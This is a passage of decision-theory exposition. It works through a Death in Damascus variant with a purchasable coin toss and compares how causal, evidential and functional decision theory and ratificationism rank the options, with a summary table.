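Let t be the man's credence that Death predicted a toss. If Death predicted a toss, the man dies whatever he does. The values of the two cities now sum to 100(1 − t), so the better one is worth at least 50(1 − t), while the toss is worth 50(1 − t) − 1. Under CDT, the man should still refuse the coin, again by a margin of at least 1.

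EDT no longer recommends paying for the coin. Suppose that Death is right 99 percent of the time about every kind of choice. When he is wrong about someone who chooses a city, he waits in the other one, and when he fails to foresee a toss, he waits in one city as usual. Each city is still worth 1, but the toss is now worth 0.01 × 50 − 1 = −0.5. FDT no longer recommends paying either, because Death foresees and punishes a procedure that selects the coin.

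| Theory | Death ignores a toss | Death kills those he expects to toss |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Either city, never the toss | Either city, never the toss |
| EDT | Pay for the toss | Either city |
| FDT | Pay for the toss | Either city |
| Ratificationism, with no free device | No acceptable option | No acceptable option |

In this variant a follower of CDT does as well as anyone else, but only the fee keeps him from tossing. If the merchant offered the coin for free, CDT would permit the toss whenever the two cities looked equally good, although tossing would halve the man's chance of survival from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The possibility that Death has foreseen a toss lowers the value of all three options equally, so under CDT it is no reason to avoid tossing.
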